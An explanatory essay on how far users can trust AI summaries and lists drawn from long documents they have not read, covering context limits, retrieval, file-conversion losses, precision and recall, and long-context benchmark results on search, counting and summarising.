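# Calibrating trust in AI summaries of long documents the user has not read

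## Unread documents, model summaries and what calibrated trust means

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can read documents on a person's behalf. A user uploads a report, a folder of contracts or several years of correspondence, asks for a summary or for every passage of a certain kind, and works from the result. Trust here means the user's belief about how likely the output is to be right or complete. That belief is calibrated when it matches the output's measured reliability. For example, a user who thinks a list contains nine in ten of the relevant items has calibrated trust if it does contain nine in ten, but too much trust if it contains six in ten.

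Trust in summaries of long documents is hard to calibrate because the user usually has nothing to compare the output with. A user can judge a cover letter by reading it, but someone who asks what is in 2,000 pages has usually not read them, and might not be able to follow them if they are a foreign court file or a set of medical records.

OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ* suggests uses such as summarising a document in simple terms, finding any references to a topic in a PDF, and counting the spreadsheet rows that share an attribute. Each of these can go wrong in two ways. A fabrication is a statement in the output that the documents do not support. An omission is something in the documents that the reader needed and the output leaves out. A suspicious reader can look up a fabrication because it appears in the output. In a summary, whether a missing detail counts as an omission depends on salience,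 meaning whether the detail belongs there given what the reader needs the summary for. A one-page summary of a long report should leave out nearly everything, but the answer to a request for every reference to a topic should include them all.

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on model output without verifying its accuracy. They also surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible answers from ChatGPT. After seeing the survey's example of such an answer, one respondent wrote that it lowered their trust further, "Especially because I had a lot of texts summarized." The respondent would have had to go back to the texts to tell which of the old summaries were faulty.

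### How documents reach a model

A model processes text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows*, this limit covers the instructions, the conversation so far, the uploaded documents and the answer. Most of the company's current models have a window of a million tokens, and some older ones have 200,000. Anthropic says accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect it calls "context rot". How much they degrade varies with the task.

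In a hypothetical sale, a company has 1,000 supplier contracts of two pages each. The team handling the sale needs a list of those with a change-of-control clause, which lets the supplier end or renegotiate the contract if the company changes hands. At 500 tokens a page, the contracts come to a million tokens, or 750,000 words, which would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages or more, which fits this estimate, but the estimate assumes short pages of plain text. For PDF files, Anthropic gives a typical range of 1,500 to 3,000 text tokens a page, plus an image of each page. At that density, the text alone would fill three to six context windows of a million tokens each.

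Products handle such a load in four ways, and many combine them.

The most direct method is to put all of the text into the context window at once, so the model receives everything without a search or selection step. If the text is too long, Anthropic's programming interface rejects the request with an error, so the user can tell that no summary was produced. However, Anthropic notes that chat interfaces such as claude.ai may manage the window on a "first in, first out" basis, dropping the oldest text as the conversation continues. Anthropic also limits each request to 600 PDF pages, and Google limits requests to its Gemini models to 1,000. The contracts would therefore need at least four requests to Anthropic or two to Google, and a person or program would have to split the folder and merge the answers.

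Retrieval gives the model only selected passages. The clearest public account is OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, a help page for models with a 128,000-token context window, whose details OpenAI warns may change without notice. Under that scheme, up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text go directly to the model, and the rest goes only to a private search index. When the user asks a question, the system searches the index and adds matching passages. With a single file, the system sends the model text from the beginning until it reaches the limit. If the team merged its contracts into one file, the model would receive the first 110 in full and could reach the other 890 only through search. If the team made ten files of 100 contracts, each file would get 11,000 tokens, enough for its first eleven contracts.

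The search is narrow. The same page describes one family of models that runs a single search for each prompt and another that typically runs two or three. A supplier contract may treat the sale of a majority of shares as an "assignment" and never use the words "change of control", so a keyword search for that phrase could miss the clause. Matching by meaning as well as by keyword helps, but the passage still has to rank high enough for the system to fetch it. OpenAI acknowledges that the approach works well for specific questions but can struggle to summarise very large documents or compare several large files. For summarising many documents, it advises asking for one at a time.

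An agent is a model that works in steps and uses software tools, here to list, search and open files. It can in principle get to every page, but what it reads depends on which files it opens and how. Anthropic's *Tools reference* documents the tools of Claude Code, an agent built mainly for programmers. Its file-finding tool returns at most 100 files, so a first listing of the contract folder would show a tenth of it. It reads long PDFs in ranges of up to 20 pages. Its text search matches within a single line by default, so a search for "change of control" misses the phrase if it is split across two lines. The software notifies the model when it cuts a file list or returns only part of a file, but the model may not pass the notice on to the user. Before version 2.1.208, a search that the software had rejected as invalid returned "No files found", the same message as a search with no matches,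 even when the text existed.

Each time the work outgrows the context window, the system summarises the earlier part of the session, discards the full text and continues from the summary, a step that vendors call compaction. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model of that name, acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* recalled having to compact as soon as users loaded large PDFs, "losing fidelity on exactly the work that mattered most". That page promotes the larger window that eased the problem, but the customer's account is consistent with OpenAI's. Small losses also compound. Suppose an agent reads the contracts in ten batches and compresses its findings after each one, with each later compression keeping 98% of the entries, a figure chosen purely for illustration.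 An entry from the first batch then has about an 83% chance of surviving the nine compressions that follow.

OpenAI's remedy, still experimental at launch, lets Astra keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows. This should help it recover a detail when a later step gives it a reason to look, but a clause missing from the notes won't provide that reason.

### What can drop out before the model reads anything

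Files are also converted before the model reads them, and the products' own documentation lists many kinds of content that this step can lose. Spreadsheets are a common case. OpenAI's *File inputs* explains that its programming interface takes up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a summary and header information generated by a model. If a user asks about row 1,400 of a contract register, the model has not received that row. Lojo's *AI Document Summaries*, a guide for IT teams, reports that Google's Gemini interface reads only the first sheet of a workbook, so if a register has one tab per country, the model would receive only the first country's data.

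Many scanned pages contain only a picture of the text, which a person can read but a text extractor cannot. Nous Research's *Document Extraction*, the documentation for an open agent called Hermes, warns that its PDF conversion reads only the text layer and that scans "silently convert to nothing". It says scans are common among legal documents, signed contracts and faxes. The software raises a warning when more than 20% of a document, or at least ten pages, yields no text, so nine scanned pages in a 200-page bundle would not trigger one. Other products, including the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs, send the model an image of each PDF page along with the text, so the same scan can be legible in one product and blank in another.

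A model may not receive a document's footnotes, comments or charts. Gemini Notebook, the research tool formerly called NotebookLM, does not import footnotes or comments from Google files and takes only the text of a web page, according to Google's *Add or discover new sources for your notebook*. OpenAI's interface drops images and charts embedded in Word and PowerPoint files. Google's rules for the Gemini interface have varied with the file extension. According to Lojo, a document in the older DOC format reaches the model with page images, while the newer DOCX format supplies text and embedded pictures but may lose the layout and charts. Few users would guess that saving a Word file in a different format changes what a model can read in it.

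These limits are documented, and a careful person could look them up. But the person who reads the summary is often not the one who uploaded the files, and the summary may not show that a tab or footnote was lost. Lojo points out that a successful upload does not establish that every relevant detail reached the model.

### One list, two measures

Now suppose all 1,000 contracts reach the model intact, and 40 of them contain a change-of-control clause. The model lists 34 contracts as having one, and 32 of those do.

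| | Clause present | Clause absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the model's list | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Not on the list | 8 | 958 | 966 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the items the model reported that are correct, here 32 of 34, or 94%. Recall is the share of the items it should have reported that it did report, here 32 of 40, or 80%. The eight missing contracts are among the 966 that the model did not list, so the elusion rate (the share of unlisted items that belonged on the list) is 0.8%.

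A conscientious member of the team opens all 34 listed contracts, finds two wrong entries and strikes them out. After reading 68 pages, she concludes that the model was right 94% of the time. If she assumes the list is also 94% complete, she overestimates its completeness by 14 points. Her check could measure only precision. She would have found the same 32 correct entries whether the folder held 33 such clauses (97% recall) or 330 (10% recall).

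Accuracy and the elusion rate also give false reassurance here, because the clause is rare. The model classified 990 of the 1,000 contracts correctly, an accuracy of 99%, but an empty list would have been 96% accurate. The elusion rate is low because fewer than one in a hundred unlisted contracts contains the clause, so opening a handful at random will usually turn up nothing. The model still missed eight contracts, a fifth of those the team needed, and nobody will approach those suppliers before the sale.

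### Trust and reliance

The vocabulary for this problem comes from automation research that predates language models. In a 2004 review of trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See treated trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does. In the contract case, trust is the team member's belief that the list is 94% complete, and reliance is writing only to the 32 suppliers.

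How much people trust a system often differs from how much they rely on it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), citing Lee and See, observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A lawyer with a closing the next morning may doubt the model's list and use it anyway. Another may think the list is excellent and still read every contract because the client's insurer requires it. Asking the first lawyer how much she trusts the model would reveal little about the risk she is taking.

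One of Ryser and colleagues' respondents conflated trust with reliance, putting their trust at 100% where "it's ok to be wrong" and at 70 to 80% where the answer "has to be correct". The model is equally accurate on the same question whatever the stakes. Higher stakes should lead the user to check the answer more, which is a matter of reliance.

Over-reliance is therefore a kind of conduct. Ibrahim and colleagues give a common definition, accepting an output when it is wrong or delegating when delegation is undesirable. Their example is a programmer who accepts insecure code from a model despite having the expertise to act differently. Both the example and the definition fit unread documents poorly. The programmer can inspect the code, but the contract team cannot see the eight missing clauses. And if over-reliance depends on whether the output was wrong, whether someone over-relied can be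 a matter of luck. For someone who cannot see the errors, a more useful test is whether they acted on the output without a check that the likely errors, and the harm those errors could do, would justify. By this test, a person can over-rely on a list that happens to be perfect, or rely reasonably on a poor one if a miss would do almost no harm.

### Calibration and resolution

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it corresponds to what the system can do. Ryser and colleagues describe the two ways calibration fails: overtrust, where trust exceeds the system's reliability, and undertrust, where a person passes up help that would have been good. Lee and See also separate calibration from resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. For summaries and lists, resolution is how much a user's trust differs between good and bad outputs. A user whose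 trust is right on average may still trust good and bad outputs equally.

The invented example can be extended to ten jobs, each a folder with 40 clauses to find. On five of them, the model finds 38 clauses in each folder, a recall of 95%. On the other five it finds 26, a recall of 65%, perhaps because the contracts are older or more oddly worded. Over all ten it finds 320 of 400 clauses, or 80%. The table compares three users by how complete they think the lists are.

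| | Five good lists | Five poor lists | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured recall | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| User who gives every list the same figure | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| User who adjusts, and is right on average | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| User who adjusts, but is too pessimistic | 80% | 50% | 65% |

The user who gives every list 80% has the average exactly right, so the problem would not show up in a survey that compared mean trust with mean recall. Yet this user is 15 points out on every list and cannot tell which lists are poor, which matters when there is a decision to make. The ten lists miss 80 clauses, 70 of them in the five poor lists. Suppose each user has time to reread five folders in full and does so without error. The user who cannot tell the lists apart will pick folders at random and recover 40 missing clauses on average. Either of the users who adjust their trust will pick the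 folders with poor lists and recover 70. The pessimist does as well here as the user with the better average, although the same pessimism would lead to needless rereading if time were not short.

Studies that report only whether people trust a model too much or too little overall leave out half of what a user needs.

### The argument that users cannot calibrate

The case against calibrated trust is that users who have not read the documents cannot match their trust in the summaries to how reliable those summaries are, either on average or from one summary to the next. The argument has six premises.

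1. Reliability varies too much by task for one level of trust to fit. A model that finds a named clause in a long file may do much worse at listing every clause of a type, or at saying what changed between two drafts, and to the user all of these feel like asking for the same thing.
2. Omissions leave nothing to inspect. Reading the list of 34 with great care reveals two wrong entries and none of the eight missing ones.
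3. The cues that readers go by do not track reliability. Fluent prose, length, a confident tone and a row of citations can accompany a complete answer or an incomplete one.
4. Experience does not correct the impression. A missed clause surfaces months later or never, so a user can finish a hundred jobs with a growing sense that the model is dependable and no evidence about what it left out.
5. Checking completeness costs as much as reading. To be sure that the 966 unlisted contracts contain no clause, somebody has to read 966 contracts, and avoiding that was the point of using the model.
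6. The model's account of its own reading cannot fill the gap. If the user asks whether the list is complete, the reply is another output of the same system, which may have no record of the tab it never received or the passage it passed over.

The premises play different roles in the argument. The claims about omissions, cues and experience each rule out one way for the user to judge how complete a summary is. All three must hold, because one dependable way would be enough. If a quick check could show roughly how many clauses a list had missed, for example, it would hardly matter that fluent prose misleads. The claim that reliability varies rules out relying on a general error rate. If models missed the same fifth of the items on every task, a user could take that figure from somebody else's tests and be well calibrated without ever seeing an omission.

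The fifth premise also conflates finding all eight missing contracts with learning that the list is about 80% complete. A user might want either. Finding every missing contract may well require reading nearly everything, but calibration requires only the estimate of completeness, which is less demanding.

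## How reliably models read long inputs, task by task

A model can be nearly perfect at one reading task and wrong about half the time at another, even when the documents are equally long. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on two standard tests at several document lengths. RULER mostly tests whether a model can find facts planted in the text, while OOLONG-synth requires it to sort and count items across the whole input.

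| Document length (tokens) | 10,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 | 320,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 on RULER | 95.4% | 95.4% | 92.9% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.4 on OOLONG-synth | 71.8% | 60.0% | 55.6% | 47.9% |

Sandlund used only 65 RULER questions and 30 OOLONG-synth questions at each length, so the individual figures are rough, but the gap at 320,000 tokens is far too large to be noise.

These results support the view that no single level of trust fits every task. Someone who learned to trust the model by asking it where a clause was would trust its count of such clauses far too much. Users could adjust for this if reliability varied predictably, for instance if the model could find a clause in a document of any length but could never count clauses reliably. Tests that isolate one ability at a time show how far such a pattern holds.

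### Finding one named item

The simplest long-input test is the needle in a haystack, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long text and asks the model for it. Scoring is easy because there is one right answer, and the tester can vary the length of the text and the position of the needle. RULER adds harder variants, including several needles at once and values that the model has to trace through the text.

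Frontier models now do so well on these searches that their scores no longer show which model is better. Even a small model found every needle at every length up to 320,000 tokens. Sandlund had trained it to read documents in pieces, with each piece of work limited to 8,000 tokens. In the contract folder, the equivalent search would be asking for the notice period in one named supplier's contract.

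Scores are lower when the facts do not stand out from the surrounding text. Roig (2026) tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on a total of 172 billion tokens in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* Roig, who works for the AI vendor Kamiwaza, generated the documents from a database of invented facts, so every question had a known answer. On questions about a single document, the best models scored about 98% with 32,000 tokens of text. Qwen3 Coder 480B, one of the larger models, fell from 93% at that length to 82% at 200,000 tokens.

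Some of Roig's questions had no answer in the documents, because they concerned an entity that did not exist or a detail the documents did not give. Llama 3.1 70B found 90% of the facts that were present at the shortest length, but it invented answers to 53% of the questions that had none. At 200,000 tokens, all eleven models that could take that much text invented answers to more than 10% of these questions. A user who knows a contract contains a price clause therefore has more reason to trust the model's account of it than a user only guessing that the clause exists.

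### Telling similar items apart

Real folders often contain many versions of the same thing, such as successive amendments to one agreement. The best-known test of whether a model can tell such items apart is MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). The model receives a long artificial conversation in which a user repeatedly asks for short pieces of writing. In an example from OpenAI's public version, the user asks for a poem about tapirs more than once and gets a different poem each time. At the end, the model must reproduce the second poem about tapirs. Searching for "tapirs" turns up all of the poems, so the model also has to track their order. In the hardest version, eight items match the description.

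OpenAI reports these scores on the eight-item version for GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, and for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Length of conversation (tokens) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 100% | 91.5% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% | 73.8% |

OpenAI reported these figures itself, and each is the best result at any reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. It left the cells for Claude and Gemini models blank. OpenAI's public version of the test grades how closely the reply matches the original text, so 73.8% is an average degree of match, not the share of times Sol chose the right item.

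Independent figures exist for older models. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on eight abilities, most of them at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. Its retrieval test was eight-item MRCR with exact matching, and its averages across lengths give the longest inputs the most weight. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 85% over lengths up to 128,000 tokens but only 50% over lengths up to a million. If outside testers confirm Astra's scores, OpenAI has largely solved a problem that leading models did poorly on earlier in the same year.

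### Counting and combining

To find every contract with a change-of-control clause, a model must judge each contract and combine the results. Several groups have tested this kind of task, and models do worst on it as the input grows.

Roig included questions that required the model to combine facts from many documents by counting, adding, comparing or listing them. Eleven of the models could be compared across the full range of lengths: seven versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, two of Zhipu's GLM and two of Meta's Llama 4. Their overall accuracy fell by an average of 23.9 points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, with losses ranging from 11 to 56 points. Accuracy fell fastest on the questions that required combining facts. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B scored 93% on both these and single-document questions. At 200,000, it scored 82% on single-document questions and 61% on combining questions.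 A user who had tried it only on a small folder would have had no reason to expect this gap.

Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) designed the test in *Oolong* so that each judgement is easy. For OOLONG-synth, they took short texts from existing collections, each with a known label such as positive or negative, and discarded any that two modest models both misread. They then combined as many as thousands of these texts into one input and asked questions such as which label is most common, how many texts carry it, or whether its share changed after a certain date. Most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. The models could label the texts well enough, so the researchers attributed the low scores to difficulty picking out the relevant items and adding up the results.

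The same team also wrote questions about transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games in which fans had recorded every dice roll and spell by hand. Models scored about the same on these transcripts as on artificial inputs of the same length, so the weakness also affects real text.

An OOLONG score doesn't measure recall, however. For numerical answers, the test multiplies the score by 0.75 for every unit of error. In the contract example, a count of 34 instead of 40 would have scored 0.75 to the power of six, or 18%, although the list had a recall of 80%. But a model that missed eight contracts and wrongly included eight others would report exactly 40 and score 100%. A score of 48% therefore shows that a count is unreliable, but not how many items are missing.

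One part of ATLAS is closer to the contract request. The model is given a query and must find the relevant passages in a large collection. It earns credit only if the passages it returns include every relevant one, up to a set number. GPT-5.2 scored 75% over lengths up to 128,000 tokens but 31% over lengths up to a million. Some of that drop may be due to missing text, because Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of any input that exceeded a model's context window.

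ATLAS's broader finding appears to contradict Roig's. Retrieval and question answering declined most in ATLAS, while Roig found that combining declined most. Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies label their tasks. In ATLAS, retrieval means choosing among eight matching items and question answering means finding all the relevant passages, so both are harder than Roig's single-document questions. Both studies found that a model can lose one ability as inputs get longer and keep another. GLM-5 lost 81% of its question-answering score in ATLAS when the longer inputs were included, but lost nothing on a test of learning to classify from examples.

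Even the wording of a request can matter. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, gave models a list of random strings and asked for a run of five that met certain spelling conditions. They then asked for all such runs, although the list still contained only one, so the correct answer was the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 93% to 59% at its high reasoning setting, while GPT-5.4 barely changed, at 95% and 93%. For some models, then, "find every clause" is a much harder request than "find the clause".

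### Why long inputs are harder

A 2025 report by the vector-database company Chroma, which popularised the term "context rot", tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as inputs got longer, even on simple tasks. But length is partly a stand-in for other things that tend to increase with it.

One factor is the number of near misses. In another of Jain and Velingker's tasks, the model had to find five consecutive strings in alphabetical order in a list of about 128,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 97% of the time, but only 1% of the time after eight decoys, each a five-string run with one pair out of order, were scattered across the input. When the same decoys were placed close to the target, it scored 98%. The effect was much weaker in natural documents, where scattered decoys lowered Opus 4.6's score from 61% to 49% and left GPT-5.4's unchanged at 36%. For a folder of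 near-identical contracts, the effect is probably somewhere in between, since the wording repeats but the supplier names and dates help to tell the documents apart.

The number of items also matters, even when the number of tokens stays the same. When Jain and Velingker replaced about 26,000 strings with 60,000 shorter ones and kept the total at 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10%. This suggests that a register of short entries could be much harder to read completely than a report of the same length, and that page counts are a poor guide to difficulty.

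Part of the difference in reliability between tasks comes from how many judgments each one requires. Suppose a model judges any single contract correctly 99.5% of the time and its errors are independent. A user who asks about one contract will almost always get a right answer. With the same accuracy per contract, a user who asks for a complete list from 1,000 contracts should expect about five errors, and the chance of a list with no errors is less than 1%.

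Models can also run out of tokens before they finish a task. Jain and Velingker capped most answers at 16,000 tokens, including the reasoning, and found that hitting this cap was the main cause of failure. Raising it to 128,000 tokens lifted GPT-5.4's score from 62% to 92% on the basic alphabetical task. Bertsch and colleagues saw a similar problem in DeepSeek-R1, which tried to label every text one by one and gave no answer in 56% of the attempts they examined. It would be more dangerous if a model worked through only part of the input and returned a tidy list, because users can see when an answer is missing but might not notice that a list is incomplete.

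Position was the first of these effects to become widely known. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues moved the document containing an answer to different places in the input. Models did best when it was near the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle. This weakness has largely disappeared for simple searches, because a model that scores 95% or more across many positions has little room to do worse in the middle. It may persist in tasks where the question doesn't tell the model what to look for, and summarising is the main example.

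### Summarising

Many users want summaries of long documents, but there is no standard score for summaries comparable to MRCR or RULER. Huang and colleagues left open-ended summarising out of ATLAS because they had no reliable way to mark it. Methods that count shared words are poor measures of quality, and scores given by another model depend on which version of that model the testers use. Markers would also have to agree on which points matter most.

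Researchers have had more success measuring faithfulness, which is whether the documents support what a summary says. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024), David Wan and colleagues found that, across six collections of long documents, models summarised the beginning and end of the input faithfully but neglected the middle. Moving important documents into the middle also made the summaries less faithful.

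Errors are also unevenly spread in the output. Joonho Yang and colleagues reported in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) that unsupported statements cluster towards the end of long summaries. A reader who checks the opening paragraphs has therefore probably checked the most reliable part. Both studies used models that are now at least a generation old, so the direction of these effects is more useful than their size.

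The most realistic test of this kind comes from a 2025 journalism study, *Not Wrong, But Untrue*. Nick Hagar, Wilma Agustianto and Nicholas Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM reporting questions about a collection of 300 documents on the litigation and policy debate over TikTok in the United States. They varied how specific the question was and how many documents the tool received, then checked the answers sentence by sentence. Overall, 30% of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The rate was about 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which Google built specifically to answer questions from a user's own sources.

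Few of these errors were invented names or numbers. More often, the tools described a source in ways the documents did not support, or turned an opinion attributed to someone into a general statement. For example, a lawyer's argument that a ban would harm small businesses might become a plain claim that it would. A reporter who checked only names, dates and figures would miss most errors of this sort. The rates also don't count omissions, so an answer that left out the most important filing in the collection could still count as free of errors.

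### The case that frontier models have moved on

Many of the worst results above come from models that a paying customer would no longer choose, and they arguably now understate what the best systems can do. Roig tested only open-weight models. In ATLAS, Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 8.5% of its overall score when the range was extended from 128,000 to a million tokens, while a version of GLM-4.7 running without extended reasoning lost 60.5%. Astra later scored more than 22 points higher than Sol on the longest MRCR inputs. Some failures in PredicateLongBench reflect the cap on output as much as the ability to read.

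Products can also avoid very long inputs by dividing the work. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that compaction improved Claude Opus 4.5's score on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, at every setting tried, by up to 5.6 points. On OOLONG-synth, Sandlund's small model performed about as well as GPT-5.4 on documents longer than 40,000 tokens, although it worked in pieces of at most 8,000 tokens.

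There is a strong argument for trusting current frontier models to search long documents and to tell similar items apart. A user who distrusts them because of 2023 reports that models could not find a fact in the middle of a document probably trusts them too little.

The evidence is weaker for counting, combining and summarising. The studies of those tasks described here all used models released before July 2026, and OpenAI's launch table for Astra gives no score for any of them. Astra may have improved at counting as much as it did at MRCR, but these results don't show whether it has. Dividing the work into pieces doesn't fully solve the problem either. Sandlund's model matched GPT-5.4 at 320,000 tokens, but with a score of only 47%. On a RULER task that requires finding the most common words, the same model fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 18% at 320,000 because it lost information when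 merging the pieces. Command-line work is also more forgiving than contract review, because an agent gets an error message when its program fails but no warning when it drops a clause.

Newer models do not always read long inputs more reliably than older ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower on MRCR than Opus 4.6 did. On *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand long online discussions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 45.7%, while the older Sonnet 4.5 averaged 54.4%. Opus 4.7 averaged 60% on the same test, but its scores on the six abilities tested ranged from 49% to 75%.

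### Which scores carry over to which requests

Needle and RULER scores are good evidence of how well a model handles requests that name one thing known to be in the documents. MRCR tests whether it can pick the right item from several that look alike, such as the third of eight amendments. For requests for a complete list or a total, Roig's combining questions, OOLONG and the passage-finding test in ATLAS are the relevant evidence, and they support much less trust. Comparing two drafts requires noticing what was removed, which another test, AbsenceBench, measures.

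A model with near-perfect retrieval can still write an incomplete summary. In MRCR, the question specifies exactly which item to return, and the tester knows that it exists. A request to summarize 1,000 contracts doesn't point to the unusual termination clause in one of them. The model has to find the clause, identify it as important and keep it while condensing everything else. A model could score 100% on MRCR and still leave the clause out, then quote it perfectly when asked about it by name, but only a user who already suspected the clause was there would think to ask.

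The first premise therefore holds, but it only rules out applying one level of trust to everything a model reads. A user can still apply several, with high trust for a named fact and much lower trust for a complete list. This alone would improve on treating all requests alike.

Users cannot determine from published scores how accurately a model will read a particular folder of documents. A score can mislead even when conditions differ only slightly from those of the test. In Roig's results, GLM 4.7's accuracy fell only from 86% to 83% between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, which made it look unusually robust, but at 200,000 tokens its accuracy was 57%.

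## Details left out, and why a reader cannot see them

The model's list of 34 contracts left out eight that plainly belonged on it. Most omissions are less clear-cut, because a summary has to drop nearly everything and people disagree about what it should have kept. The second premise is that omissions leave nothing to inspect, and whether that is true depends partly on what counts as an omission.

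### What counts as an omission

Some of the most precise definitions of an omission come from medicine, where hospitals already use models to summarise patient records. In *OmitEHR* (2026), Lin, Welch and colleagues judge separately whether each sentence of a record is salient, meaning it belongs in the summary, and whether it is covered, meaning its content appears there. They define an omission as a sentence that is salient but not covered.

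Leaving out a supplier's fax number is legitimate compression by this definition, because the number has no bearing on the sale. A paraphrased clause counts as included even if none of the words match. A fabrication is the reverse of an omission, but one mistake can be both. If a contract requires 30 days' notice and the summary gives 90, the summary contains a fabricated figure and omits the real one.

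An omission can be partial. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues, who work for a company that sells evaluation tools, built test cases by deleting facts from notes of medical consultations. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed, mostly because the fact survived somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally. Of their 293 test notes with an omission, 57 still stated the deleted fact in full, usually under a different heading. For example, an examination finding might be missing from the examination section but still appear in the doctor's closing impression. Someone who turned straight to the examination section would miss a finding that they could recover by reading the whole note.

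Whether a missing detail counts as an omission or as compression also depends on the length of the summary. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label every source sentence that a good summary should have kept but the model's summary did not cover. For short radiology reports, with summaries more than half as long as the source, it labelled 9% of the sentences as omissions. For hospital discharge records averaging 358 sentences, with summaries a tenth as long as the source, it labelled 61%. A summary that short has little room for 61% of the source's sentences, even if many of them repeat each other. An omission rate therefore means little unless the reader also knows how short the summary was and who decided what it should contain.

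Clinicians also leave out a great deal when they write summaries. Lin and colleagues compared 2.9 million sentences from the records of 5,000 hospital stays with the summaries clinicians wrote. According to GPT-5-mini's labels, the summaries directly stated the content of 6% of the sentences and indirectly reflected another 31%. They did not reflect the remaining 63% at all, though most of those omissions were presumably good editing.

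### True findings without their qualifiers

A summary can also keep a finding and drop the condition that limited it. The remaining sentence then claims more than the source did, but it may still have a clear basis in the document, so a reader who checks it quickly could be satisfied.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the papers and abstracts they summarised. One abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This sentence left out the doses, the time limit, the placebo comparison and the lack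 of effect on body mass index. It also added the word "safe", which had no counterpart in the conclusion that Peters and Chin-Yee quoted.

Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category of people or things without a quantifier, reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a conclusion. When the models were simply asked for a summary, the number rose to 65 in ChatGPT-4o's summaries, 89 in Llama 3.3's and 40 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, although none of the Claude models differed significantly from the originals in the main analysis.

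These texts were abstracts, so the length of the source does not explain why the models dropped the qualifiers. The brevity of the summaries does not explain it either, because experts wrote short summaries without the same problem. The researchers compared the models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with short expert summaries published by a journal. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles, while the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with a plain request, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced fewer generalised conclusions with that prompt.

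The count includes some mild cases. For example, one model changed a statement that coffee "did not result in" more premature heartbeats to say that it "does not significantly increase" them, which few readers would call misleading. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims. They tested the newest of the ten models in March 2025, so their results are a poor guide to current error rates. The kind of error matters more here than the rate, because readers can't catch it by checking whether a statement appears in the source. They have to compare the statement's scope with the original's.

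### Three hard cases

The definition does not specify who decides what is salient. Lin and colleagues define salience as the probability that a clinician would include the content, and a model can learn this probability from thousands of past summaries. That standard is sensible for a typical reader, but it may not work well for three kinds of detail.

Some details matter only to one reader. Suppose a supplier's contract allows it to move production to another country, and the company's most likely buyer cannot import from there. Most summaries of supplier contracts would skip the clause, so it isn't salient by the statistical standard, but for this team it could decide the sale. The team's own needs are the right standard for judging how far it should trust the summary, because the team bears the consequences of what is left out. By that standard, the missing clause is an omission even if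 the model had no information showing that it mattered. A recall figure measured against typical readers' needs can therefore be too high for a reader with unusual needs.

Other details matter only when read alongside another document. Two contracts might each promise a different supplier the exclusive right to provide the same part. Each promise is ordinary on its own, but together they put the company in breach of one contract or the other. Lin and colleagues' model scores each sentence in the context of the whole hospital stay, which is the right approach for such cases. A user who follows OpenAI's advice to summarise documents one at a time could get two faultless summaries and never learn of the conflict. If nobody has uploaded the second contract, no system could connect the two, even though the reader still needs the detail.

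The hardest case is a detail the reader would have asked about if they had known it existed. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) describes Elena Glassman's search for the daily dose of folate in pregnancy. Google showed extracts from two sources, one with a dose ten times the other. When she opened the pages, she found that the higher dose applied only to pregnancies at higher risk of a neural tube defect. She had not known that the recommendation differed by risk group, so she could not have asked which group she was in.

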